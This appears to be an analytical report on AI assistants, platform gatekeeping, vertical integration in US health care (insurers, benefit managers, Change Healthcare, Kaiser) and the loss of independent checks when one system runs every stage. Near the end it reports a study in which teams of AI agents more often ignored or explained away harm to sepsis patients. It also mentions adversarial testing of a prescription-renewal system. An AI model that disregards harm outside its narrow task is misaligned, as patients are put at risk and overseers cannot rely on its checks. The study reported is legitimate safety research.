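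An assistant that hides its identity also makes fraud harder to detect, because the shop can't easily tell an authorised purchase from one made by a thief with a stolen password. Amazon's terms have required all assistants to identify themselves since 4 March 2026. This is reasonable, and Zocdoc has a similar requirement. But identification would also let Amazon block every assistant that complies, and Perplexity has little reason to label Comet's traffic as long as doing so gets Comet blocked.

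Heavy traffic can justify limits on how many messages or page requests an assistant sends, whoever owns it, but it is a poor reason for a ban that exempts the platform owner's own assistant. Meta's switch from a ban to a fee also weakens its technical argument. A fee can reduce traffic, but one based on the cost of handling messages shouldn't drive out the companies that pay it unless that cost is very high.

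Amazon also argued that Comet may miss the best price or delivery option and spoil the shopping experience. Assistants do make such mistakes, but the court questioned how much this would damage Amazon's reputation, since shoppers had chosen to use the assistant. The personalised pages that Amazon says assistants bypass also let it show adverts.

A refusal is more credible if the owner holds its own assistant to the same rule and if a milder measure wouldn't remove the danger. Zocdoc's conditions are mild and leave the choice of assistant to the patient. Amazon's demand for identification is easy to defend, but its request that Meta remove the shop from Muse altogether is harder to explain by the faults Amazon lists. Amazon also turned Perplexity away before Comet's release, which suggests that it objected to outside assistants in general and not only to Comet's behavior.

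Amazon replies that a business shouldn't need a special reason to refuse an assistant. It compares itself to a restaurant, which can decide whether a delivery app may take orders for it. This is a good argument for a restaurant, because its refusal mostly affects its own sales. But Amazon also decides for the independent sellers in its marketplace, some of whom might welcome orders from any assistant. The comparison weakens as more of these sellers depend on Amazon.

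### Who ends up with the chokepoint

So far, these disputes have favoured the platform wherever users have no good substitute for it. Perplexity won its appeal, yet Amazon blocked another assistant within two weeks of the court's refusal to rehear the case. Phone makers have an even greater advantage because their software runs beneath every app and they can build in their own assistant. The European Commission has tried to remove this advantage, but US courts have mostly left it in place.

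Medical appointments are different because thousands of separate practices offer them. If a clinic refuses an assistant, it loses some patients and the assistant can book elsewhere. The assistant used by the most patients and the intermediary that handles the most clinic calendars are therefore more likely than any single clinic to control access.

An order to open a platform can remove a chokepoint, but it can also move it elsewhere. Free access to WhatsApp helps a small newcomer find users, but it also gives ChatGPT, already the largest assistant, another way to reach people. The Commission's order governs which assistants may talk to WhatsApp's users, but not which clinics and shops each assistant tells them about.

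## What vertical integration has done in health care

US hospitals and health insurers were buying businesses at successive stages of medical care long before Amazon did. Their record is the closest available evidence of what a company does when it can send a patient from its own doctor to its own pharmacy, and researchers have years of bills to study. These companies direct patients mainly through insurance contracts rather than an AI assistant, so their record applies to AI bundles only where the incentives are similar.

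### How one company comes to own the stages

A patient with leukaemia might get insurance through an employer. The insurer collects premiums and pays for care. A doctor at a clinic prescribes imatinib, a generic cancer drug. A pharmacy benefit manager, which works for the insurer or the employer, keeps the formulary, the list of drugs the plan covers. It also negotiates discounts with drug makers, chooses which pharmacies the patient can use and sets what each pharmacy receives for the drug. A claims processor, or clearinghouse, sends the clinic's bills to the insurer.

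UnitedHealth Group owns a business at each of these stages. UnitedHealthcare is its insurer, Optum Rx is its benefit manager, and Change Healthcare processes claims. Optum also includes a specialty pharmacy and more than 90,000 employed or affiliated doctors. CVS Health combines the insurer Aetna, the benefit manager Caremark and the country's largest pharmacy chain. Cigna owns the benefit manager Express Scripts and the specialty pharmacy Accredo.

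The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency, has studied these groups since 2022. According to its interim staff report *Pharmacy Benefit Managers* (2024), Caremark, Express Scripts and Optum Rx handled 79 percent of US prescription claims, up from 52 percent for the top three in 2004. The combined revenue of UnitedHealth, CVS, Cigna and a fourth group, Humana, grew from 14 to 22 percent of national health spending between 2016 and 2023. These percentages aren't market shares, because insurers pass most of their premiums on to hospitals and medical practices, many of which they don't own.

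Patients rarely choose their benefit manager, and many have never heard of it. But Caremark, one such manager, serves 103 million people, and a pharmacy that rejects its terms can lose those customers' insured prescriptions.

### When hospitals buy doctors' practices

Capps, Dranove and Ody (2018), in *The effect of hospital acquisitions of physician practices on prices and spending*, found that prices for doctors' services rose by an average of 14.1 percent after hospitals bought the doctors' practices. Hospitals bought nearly 10 percent of the practices in the sample between 2007 and 2013. The theory of double marginalisation gives a reason to expect lower prices after such mergers.

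Nearly half of the price increase came from payment rules. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, and many private insurers pay more in total for some services when a hospital owns the practice, because the hospital can add a facility fee even if the same doctor treats the same patient in the same room. The rest of the increase fits better with bargaining power, since prices rose more where the hospital had a larger share of the local inpatient market.

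Capps and colleagues also found that patients' total spending rose by 4.9 percent when hospitals bought primary care practices. Doctors and hospitals could save money by working together to avoid unnecessary treatment, but any such savings were too small to offset the higher prices. The spending figure doesn't measure whether patients got better care.

An earlier study found a larger effect in a different kind of deal. Medical Xpress (2017) reported that four years after two hospital-owned systems bought three groups of clinics, the clinics' average prices were 32 to 47 percent higher than the researchers expected them to be without the purchases. Prices also rose at clinics the two systems already owned. The purchases combined competing clinics as well as linking clinics to hospitals, so the price increases can't be attributed entirely to vertical integration.

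### What an insurer pays its own doctors

US law requires insurers to spend at least 80 or 85 percent of premiums, depending on the type of plan, on medical care and quality improvement. The share they spend is called the medical loss ratio. This requirement gives an insurer that owns clinics an unusual reason to pay them generously.

Suppose an insurer under the 85 percent rule collects $100 in premiums, and the patients' care costs $75 to provide. If the insurer pays independent doctors $75, it must refund $10 and keeps $15 for administration and profit. If it owns the clinic, it can pay the clinic $85 for the same care. The insurer still keeps $15, the clinic makes $10, and the customers get no refund. The motive is the same as in Posner's example, where a monopolist whose computer price is capped collects the rest of its profit on punch cards.

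*UnitedHealthcare Pays Optum Providers More Than Non-Optum Providers* (Arnold and Fulton, 2025) uses the prices that insurers have to publish to compare how much UnitedHealthcare and its rivals pay Optum practices relative to other practices. The comparison with rivals is needed in case Optum's doctors are more expensive for every insurer. On average, UnitedHealthcare's relative price for Optum was 17 percent higher than its rivals'. In markets where UnitedHealthcare had at least a quarter of customers, it was 61 percent higher. For example, if rivals pay Optum practices $110 for a visit, and all the insurers pay other practices $100, UnitedHealthcare would pay Optum about $129 at the average difference and $177 at the larger one.

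The study's data covered 385,434 prices at 21,458 practices in 28 metropolitan areas, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Optum physicians are paid 17% more than peers*. Only 705 of those prices were between UnitedHealthcare and Optum, and the study covered 14 procedure codes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Study suggests UnitedHealthcare pays Optum docs more than other providers*. UnitedHealth called the study "flat-out wrong" and told Healthcare Dive that it pays Optum and other providers at similar rates. Arnold and Fulton describe the gap as a possible sign of gaming the spending rule or of attempted foreclosure, but their study does not show which explanation is correct.

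The pattern is different at UnitedHealth's surgery centres. A study published in September 2026 found that UnitedHealthcare paid lower facility fees than three large rival insurers at centres that Optum owned. The headline difference was $1,625 per procedure, according to Becker's ASC Review's *UnitedHealthcare paid its own ASCs $1,625 less than other payers for procedures*. An insurer inflating payments to its own businesses to satisfy the spending rule would pay more than its rivals. A large insurer may also get good prices at centres it doesn't own, so ownership may not explain the whole difference.

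Vertical integration can raise prices for the owner's rivals even when it keeps them low for the owner. After Optum bought 24 surgery centres, the centres charged competing insurers 11 percent more, or $239 per procedure on average, across seven common services. Becker's ASC Review's *Optum ASC acquisitions tied to price increases for rival insurers* describes the study, which used claims from 2015 to 2018. Optum's surgery business, SCA Health, objected that the study relied on narrow data and limited markets. If the result holds more widely, a rival insurer has to raise its premiums or send patients elsewhere, and either makes UnitedHealthcare's plans more attractive.

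Hospitals that own insurance plans mostly show smaller price differences. *Most hospitals with vertically integrated MA plans charge similar prices* (Mackleby, 2026) examined hospitals whose owners also offer Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The hospitals' own plans paid 5.3 percent more on average than other plans for the same procedure at the same hospital. As in the Optum study, the difference was larger in concentrated insurance markets.

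Ownership may also change how much the government pays an insurer. Medicare pays Advantage plans a monthly amount per member, and more for members with more serious recorded diagnoses. Using Medicare records from 2016 to 2022, researchers compared more than 200 practices that UnitedHealth bought with similar practices it didn't buy. They found that the purchases were associated with roughly $265 million in additional Medicare Advantage payments in 2022, according to the Brown University School of Public Health (2026). The study is a working paper, but its comparison group makes it stronger evidence than Optum's growth alone.

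### Benefit managers and their own pharmacies

The three largest benefit managers own pharmacies, and benefit managers decide what a pharmacy earns. The FTC's 2024 report examined two generic cancer drugs, one of them imatinib, and found that the benefit managers sometimes paid their own pharmacies 20 to 40 times the estimated cost of buying the drugs. On these two drugs alone, the pharmacies took in nearly $1.6 billion above that cost in under three years.

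Two drugs could have been exceptions, so FTC staff extended the analysis to 51 drugs in *Specialty Generic Drugs* (2025). Specialty drugs are mostly expensive medicines for serious conditions such as cancer, HIV and multiple sclerosis. Staff estimated markups by comparing what the pharmacies were paid with acquisition costs from a national survey, whose data come mainly from small pharmacies. Large pharmacies usually pay less for drugs, so the real markups were probably higher than the estimates. The table covers the 46 drugs with data for 2020 to 2022, as dispensed by the benefit managers' own pharmacies.

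| Markup over estimated cost | Drugs, employer and other commercial plans | Drugs, Medicare drug plans |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 8 | 7 |
| 10% to 100% | 9 | 12 |
| 100% to 1,000% | 19 | 22 |
| More than 1,000% | 10 | 5 |

In commercial plans, the benefit managers' own pharmacies had markups above 1,000 percent on ten drugs, compared with four at unaffiliated pharmacies. In Medicare drug plans, the numbers for the two kinds of pharmacy were generally similar. Medicare plans must accept any pharmacy that meets their standard terms, while commercial plans can limit patients to a few pharmacies. This rule may explain part of the difference, but it didn't prevent large markups, and the two kinds of plan differ in other ways.

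The most profitable prescriptions also went disproportionately to the owners' pharmacies. Those pharmacies dispensed 44 percent of all commercial prescriptions for the drugs in the study, but 72 percent of those with a markup above $1,000. FTC staff took this as a sign of possible steering. The figures don't rule out that these pharmacies handled more of the most complicated medicines for practical reasons.

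From 2017 to 2022, the owners' pharmacies received $7.3 billion more than the estimated cost of the drugs. Not all of this was profit, because pharmacies also have staff and other costs. The benefit managers made about $1.4 billion more from spread pricing, billing the insurer or employer more than they paid the pharmacy. About 90 percent of that came from prescriptions at unaffiliated pharmacies, so a benefit manager can profit even when the patient goes elsewhere.

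Some employers didn't know how much they were paying. FTC staff found emails in which employers and their consultants complained about the markup on one drug but were apparently unaware of the markups on others. If employers missed these markups despite having money at stake and often hiring experts, a patient seems unlikely to notice a similar one in an assistant's list of suggestions.

The industry accused the FTC of bias and argued that weakening benefit managers would leave patients at the mercy of drug makers, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak objected that the agency had promised to examine the effect on patients' access to drugs and their affordability, and that the first report didn't do so. Her criticism is fair, since that report had pricing data on only two drugs. The second report answered her criticism in part, and all five commissioners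 voted to let staff publish it. Neither report established what the same drugs would have cost if the companies had been separate.

### The insulin settlements

In September 2024, the FTC sued the three benefit managers over insulin. It accused them of favouring versions with high list prices because these came with larger rebates, which are payments from the drug maker after the sale. Suppose one version lists at $300 with a $200 rebate and another lists at $100 with no rebate. Both cost $100 after rebates, but a patient who owes 20 percent of the list price pays $60 for the first and $20 for the second.

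According to Goodwin (2026), the companies responded that drug makers set list prices, and that rebates make drug makers compete and can lower members' costs. Both points can be true even when patients pay more at the pharmacy counter.

In a settlement on 4 February 2026, Express Scripts agreed to stop tying its pay to list prices in its standard offer and to introduce a way of paying community pharmacies based on what they actually spend on drugs (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The FTC expects the settlement to save patients up to $7 billion over ten years. Optum Rx reached a tentative deal in June (Olsen, 2026, *UnitedHealth, FTC reach proposed settlement in insulin case*).

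Caremark followed on 14 July. It must prefer the lowest-cost drugs on its standard formularies and pass the savings it negotiates on to clients, according to *CVS Caremark reaches settlement with FTC over insulin suit* (Parduhn, 2026). The FTC says the settlement also bars Caremark from unfairly interfering with pharmacies that work with outside companies to help patients get their medicines. The agency puts the possible savings at up to $8.5 billion over ten years, according to *FTC secures settlement with Caremark* (Lutton, 2026). Both savings figures are upper limits and come from the agency that negotiated the deals.

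The FTC settlements do not break up the groups. According to CVS Health's *CVS Caremark announces agreement with FTC* (2026), the deal ended every outstanding FTC case and investigation into the company, including those on vertical integration. The American Economic Liberties Project complained in *FTC’s Settlement With CVS Caremark is Another Win For Big Medicine* (2026) that Caremark would stay inside the same "vertically integrated healthcare empire". Congressional Democrats also criticised the lack of fines and repayments to patients, according to *Democrats attack FTC settlements with PBMs* (2026) from NCPA, a trade group for independent pharmacists. The settlements change how the benefit managers may use their position, so the effect depends on whether the FTC can check formularies and payments for years.

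### When one shared stage failed

Sending so much through a single company creates risks besides higher prices. Change Healthcare, which UnitedHealth bought in October 2022, handled about 15 billion health care transactions a year and roughly one in three US patient records. It checked whether patients had insurance, carried claims from clinics and pharmacies to insurers, and returned payments. The Department of Justice had tried to block the purchase, mainly because UnitedHealth would gain access to rival insurers' data, but a court let it go ahead.

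On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a Change Healthcare remote-access portal. UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty, later told Congress that the portal lacked multi-factor authentication, a second check such as a code sent to a phone. Nine days after the break-in, the attackers encrypted Change Healthcare's systems. UnitedHealth disconnected the systems to stop the attack from spreading and paid a ransom of $22 million in bitcoin. The attackers had taken data on about 192.7 million people, by the company's final count, which is more than half of the US population.

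After the attack on UnitedHealth's clearinghouse, pharmacies could no longer check many patients' insurance, and clinics went on treating patients without getting paid. In a March survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals by the American Hospital Association, 94 percent reported financial damage and 74 percent reported a direct effect on patient care, such as delays in getting treatment authorised. UnitedHealth restored most electronic pharmacy claims in about two weeks and began to reconnect its medical claims network after about four. The clearinghouse wasn't fully restored until November, about nine months after the attack.

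Clinics could send claims through competing clearinghouses such as Availity and Waystar, through some insurers' websites, or on paper. But a clinic that changes clearinghouses has to connect its software and register again with each insurer, and some insurers took electronic claims only through Change. Small practices had the least cash to get through the wait. UnitedHealth lent providers about $9 billion without interest, so many clinics came to depend on a company that also owned competing clinics.

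Many organizations already relied on Change before UnitedHealth bought it, and an attack on an independent Change could have done just as much damage, so the case is better evidence about concentration than about ownership. It also shows that a competitor is of limited use in an emergency if switching takes weeks. If a booking intermediary failed, patients could phone their clinics, but only if the clinics still had people to answer.

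### The company that holds the records

A company can also control a stage without handling any money. Epic's software holds the records of a large share of American patients, and about 42 percent of US acute care hospitals used it in 2024, according to the research firm KLAS. Hospitals own or control the data, but outside requests for it usually go through Epic's system.

Particle Health, a start-up that collects patients' records for other companies, sued Epic in September 2024 after Epic stopped answering requests from some of Particle's customers. Particle said Epic was using its strength in record software to keep a rival out of the separate market for software that gives insurers access to records. Epic said it was protecting patients' privacy. The network used to exchange records required hospitals to answer requests made for treatment, but Epic suspected that some of Particle's customers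 wanted the records for other purposes, including finding clients for lawsuits.

In September 2025, Judge Naomi Reice Buchwald dismissed some of Particle's claims but let the central monopolisation claims proceed. At that stage, a judge considers only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it happened, so she didn't decide whether Epic's privacy concern was real or a pretext.

The dispute resembles the one between Amazon and Perplexity, but Epic is harder for a patient to avoid than Amazon is for a shopper, who can buy the same washing machine elsewhere. One hospital may hold the only record of a patient's allergy or old scan. Epic announced its own assistant for patients, Emmie, in August 2025, so it has a commercial interest in how well other assistants can read the records, as well as a duty to keep them safe.

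### Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente is more integrated than most of these groups and has a much better reputation. It combines a nonprofit insurer, hospitals, pharmacies and medical groups that work almost entirely for its more than 12 million members. Members pay a premium, and the insurer gives the medical groups a budget based largely on how many people they look after. Most of the doctors earn a salary. An extra scan or hospital night therefore costs the organisation money and brings in no additional fee.

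Kaiser's treatment of high blood pressure is the best-known result. From 2001, its Northern California region kept a single list of patients with the condition, gave all its doctors the same treatment guidelines and let medical assistants check patients without an appointment. Marc Jaffe and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2013 that the share of these patients with controlled blood pressure rose from 43.6 percent in 2001 to 80.4 percent in 2009. The national average for comparable health plans rose from 55.4 to 64.1 percent. A shared record and a common budget make such a programme easier to run, but the study can't separate their effect from that of good management.

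Kaiser also used hospitals sparingly. In a 2003 *BMJ* paper, Chris Ham and colleagues compared hospital use among older patients for 11 common causes of admission. England's National Health Service (NHS) used three and a half times as many bed days as Kaiser for a population of the same size. In a paper a year earlier, Richard Feachem and colleagues had argued that Kaiser got better results than the NHS for a similar cost per person. Critics replied that the paper's cost adjustments favoured Kaiser and that Kaiser's members were healthier and better off than the British population. The evidence on quality and hospital use is stronger than the evidence that Kaiser is cheap.

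The model has been hard to copy. Kaiser itself gave up its operations in Texas, North Carolina and the north-eastern states around the end of the 1990s, partly because it had too few members there to support its own network. In 2023, it agreed to a $200 million settlement with California's regulator, including a $50 million fine, over long waits for mental health care. Such problems are to be expected when fixed budgets reward an organisation for providing less and members can't easily use outside doctors at the plan's expense.

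Kaiser is also susceptible to the incentives of Medicare Advantage. In January 2026, its affiliates agreed to pay $556 million to settle government allegations that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to records after visits to increase payments. Kaiser didn't admit wrongdoing.

### Which of these incentives AI bundles share

Ownership alone doesn't explain these results, since Kaiser owns more of the chain than a hospital that has bought a few practices. How a company is paid seems to matter more. A company paid for each service gains from every referral within the group, while one with a fixed budget gains from avoiding unnecessary care but also from withholding care that patients need.

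AI bundles currently resemble the first kind more than the second. Suppose a $49 video visit costs Amazon $30 to provide, so each extra visit earns it $19. If the visit is free with a subscription, Amazon loses $30 on each one, which gives it a reason to answer simple questions without a clinician. But if half of these visits lead to a prescription from Amazon's pharmacy, the free visits become profitable once the pharmacy earns more than $60 per prescription. Amazon then has a financial interest in whether a consultation that is free to the patient ends in a prescription.

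| Feature | Insurers with their own benefit managers | Kaiser Permanente | AI bundles in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings in more money | Premiums, services and prescriptions | More members, not more treatment | Visits and prescriptions, or a fee per new patient |
| What the payer can see | Employers see the total, but often not the markup | Members see the premium and their own charges | Patients see a price, but may not see a commission |
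| Use of outside suppliers | Allowed within the network, sometimes at a higher cost | Mostly emergencies and approved referrals | Allowed, though the assistant may not suggest them |

AI bundles lack some of the insurers' weaknesses. The medical loss ratio rule doesn't apply to a company that sells visits directly, and a posted price of $49 is much easier to compare than a payment between two parts of UnitedHealth. A patient who dislikes the price can leave before the next visit, while an employee usually has to wait a year to change insurance plans.

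In several of the studies, the results varied with the level of competition. Hospitals with larger market shares raised prices more, and UnitedHealthcare's relative payments to Optum were highest where the insurer had the most customers. This suggests that the effects of AI bundles may depend on the choice of clinics in each local market as well as on an assistant's national market share.

Regulation can help or make matters worse. Extra payments to hospital-owned practices rewarded hospitals for buying them, and a limit on insurers' profits may have encouraged insurers to move those profits to their clinics. But where Medicare required plans to admit any qualified pharmacy, markups were similar at pharmacies inside and outside the plan's corporate group. A company whose AI bundle starts taking insurance would come under many of these rules and might respond to them in the same ways.

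### Publicly run systems

Much of what vertical integration has done in health care depends on private insurance. In England, the NHS pays family doctors largely by their number of registered patients, and patients who pay for medicines pay a flat charge per item. A family doctor can't raise a patient's insurance bill by joining a hospital, and no private benefit manager decides which pharmacy gets a markup of 1,000 percent. The owner of an assistant that booked only NHS appointments would have little to gain from the pricing practices the FTC described.

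Public health care also faces the risk of a shared failure. In June 2024, a ransomware attack hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests and other lab work for hospitals and family doctors in south-east London. The two hospital trusts most affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. Long waits for public care can also give a private assistant a chance to sell private care, because a patient who asks it for the next NHS appointment may be willing to pay for a same-day video visit.

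## What happens to oversight when one system runs every stage

When a patient asks for more blood pressure tablets, a doctor's practice, a pharmacy and often an insurer all handle the request. Each keeps its own records and can refuse. The patient waits longer as a result, but someone at one stage may catch a mistake made at another. If a single AI assistant runs every stage, the doctor and the pharmacist may still be involved, but they may see only what the assistant shows them and may work for the company that runs it.

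### The checks between stages

A pharmacist compares a new prescription with the patient's other medicines and can phone the prescriber about a dangerous dose. A pharmacist who works for the assistant's company is still licensed and can refuse to dispense. But if the assistant supplies the allergy list to both the prescriber and the pharmacist, neither will see an allergy on screen if the list omits it. The prescriber whom the pharmacist phones may also work for the same company. In Utah, software from the start-up Doctronic has handled some prescription renewals since January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets a pharmacist who doubts a renewal refer it to one of Doctronic's own physicians.

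An independent family doctor can send a patient to any dermatologist and stop using one who does poor work. US rules on Medicare referrals let a company require the doctors it employs to refer within the group, unless the patient prefers someone else, the insurer chooses the provider, or the doctor thinks the referral would be against the patient's medical interest. These exceptions still apply when one company runs every stage, but they are of little use if the company's AI assistant has already booked the in-house specialist.

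Insurers have a financial reason to question other companies' bills, and they can compare one clinic's billing with another's. They have less reason to question the bills of a clinic they own. When patients pay for visits themselves, as with Amazon's pay-per-visit care, no insurer receives a bill to question, though an insurer that pays for the medicine can still question the prescription.

Separate records can expose a mistake. A pharmacy's history may list a drug as current when the hospital's notes show that a doctor stopped it last month. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) distinguishes the two as a fill record and "a clinical narrative". If both come from one database, they will agree even when they are wrong. Comparing records can then catch the mistake only for patients who still have records elsewhere.

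Outsiders can complain without risking their jobs. On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards and asked the state to suspend the programme. The state refused, but members of the medical and pharmacy boards also raised concerns about particular drugs. In May, the state's AI office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the programme and requiring questions about bleeding before each renewal of certain blood thinners. Outsiders can still make complaints like these when one company runs every stage, but they need a way to see what it is doing.

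### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose each of the eight stages of a medical visit succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all eight succeed is

0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92,

so about one visit in 13 goes wrong somewhere. If people at later stages catch and repair half of the failures, each stage in effect succeeds 99.5 percent of the time, and 96 percent of visits go right.

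How much a check helps depends on whether it can fail for the same reason as the work it checks. Suppose 2 percent of prescriptions are wrong and an independent pharmacist catches 70 percent of those. The share that gets through is

2% × 0.3 = 0.6%.

Now suppose that in half of the wrong prescriptions, the pharmacist has the same blind spot as the prescriber, such as the same incomplete allergy list, and catches nothing. The pharmacist still catches 70 percent of the rest, so the share that gets through is

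2% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 1.3%.

In 100,000 prescriptions, that is 1,300 undetected errors instead of 600, although the pharmacist is just as careful as before.

Separate ownership doesn't guarantee independent oversight. A clinic and an insurer could make the same mistake if both use OpenAI's models. Even two departments of one company could check each other well if they had different information and neither lost money by objecting.

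### Errors that handovers cause

Keeping the stages separate also creates errors. According to the Utah memorandum, pharmacists often find discrepancies in medication lists when patients move between hospitals, family doctors and pharmacies. By 2021, about 96 percent of nonfederal acute care hospitals in the US and 78 percent of office-based physicians had used certified electronic records, but many of these systems still exchanged information poorly.

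There is good evidence that better handovers prevent harm. In 2014, Amy Starmer and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on nine hospitals that taught junior doctors in children's wards a standard way to hand over patients at the end of a shift. Medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable injuries by 30 percent, while the hospitals kept both the handover and the second doctor. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the training, so other changes may have contributed.

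Human checks can be superficial too. According to the memorandum, doctors covering for colleagues often work through a queue of renewal requests with little review of recent test results, although precise national data are limited. A fair evaluation would therefore compare an AI system with the care patients actually get.

In the prescription example, joining the stages would still be safer if handovers between separate systems caused enough errors. Suppose handovers introduce errors into a further share *h* of prescriptions, and the independent pharmacist catches 70 percent of those as well. The separate system lets through (2% + *h*) × 0.3, while the joined one lets through 1.3 percent. These rates are equal when *h* is about 2.3 percent. Above that, the joined system is safer despite its weaker check. Determining which system is safer therefore requires measuring the error rates as well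 as examining the design.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's agreement with Doctronic lets Doctronic's software renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agreement covers 192 medicines, including drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes controlled substances. The software can't start a new treatment or change a dose.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The software then looks up the latest prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, and asks the patient about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. If the answers meet its guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise, it passes the case to a physician. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. The pharmacy can see that the renewal came from an AI system.

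The agreement reduces physicians' review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, they check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they check every decision afterwards. Then they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. A sample of that size can reveal a rising error rate, but physicians never see at least 90 percent of the wrong renewals. The plan also has a language model review all patient interactions, which adds an independent check only if that model doesn't make the same mistakes as the system it reviews.

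Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed these cases, and at least one of the two physicians approved 97 percent of all recommended renewals. The software escalated the remaining 28 percent of requests to physicians, who considered 31 percent of those escalations overly cautious.

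The 97 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The second physician saw only cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the approval rate. Both physicians worked for Doctronic. They judged each case on the information its software had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom that the software's questions hadn't covered. The state has begun an independent review.

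After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to trick the software, and the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The American College of Physicians objects to renewals without a physician's review because a refill request can give the physician a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. This matters most for long-term illness, the programme's main use, where recent test results and examinations are most informative, according to the state's own memorandum.

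The programme has moved slowly. Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request in early November. But Utah has also approved three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. One allows an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, though doctors must still review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

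### Google's system in a Boston clinic

Google tested its medical chatbot AMIE with several human checks in place. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston. AMIE asked follow-up questions and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. A physician watched each chat live and could stop it if the patient might come to harm. The physician then corrected any errors with the patient, who later saw a different clinician.

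The supervisors never had to stop a chat. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, and its top three included it in 75 percent. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and treatment plans as similar in overall quality to the clinicians', but found the clinicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

The supervisors stopped no chats, but the chats may still have contained errors, since supervisors could correct minor ones afterwards. The clinicians also received AMIE's list before the visit, so it may have influenced both their diagnoses and the patient's chart, from which the researchers took the final diagnosis. The study excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints. It is good evidence that such a system can take a history safely under close supervision, but a company would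 save little physician time if it assigned a physician to watch every chat.

### Clinicians who rely on the software

A human reviewer helps less if the software's answer influences the reviewer's own. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent.

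Training in AI may not prevent this. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases, with advice from a language model, to 44 doctors who had completed an AI course. The group that received correct advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the group that received errors in three cases scored 73.3 percent. The researchers planted the errors, so the trial measures how doctors respond to bad advice, not how often they would receive it.

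Reviewers may also lose the skill to work without AI. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. If using AI did weaken doctors' skills, that is a problem for any plan that relies on them to take over when the software fails.

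### Checking within a team of AI models

A company might divide the work of a medical visit among several AI agents, one for booking, another for prescriptions and so on, and have them check each other. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined how safely such teams act. The researchers asked single agents and teams to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to give up.

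Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished system was safe. When they did notice harm outside their own task, they more often ignored it or explained it away. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the researchers told the reviewers to focus on safety. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to fix any part of the program.

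The study gives a reason to doubt that a company can replace the pharmacist's check by adding another agent, unless that agent is responsible for the whole result and can change it. But the 59-point figure doesn't predict what would happen in a medical bundle, because the agents were writing software, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another of the study's tasks.

### Approving the result at the end

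Patient approval, which an assistant's company may describe as the final check on a booking, catches only some mistakes, such as an appointment on the wrong day. By then the assistant has chosen the type of care, the booking service, the clinician, the time and the pharmacy. If it had four options at each of these five steps, the patient sees one of 4⁵ = 1,024 possible combinations. The patient can't tell from the approval screen that the assistant failed to reach a hospital's records or left out a cheaper clinic. Refusing is also inconvenient, because the patient has to start again and may lose the appointment.

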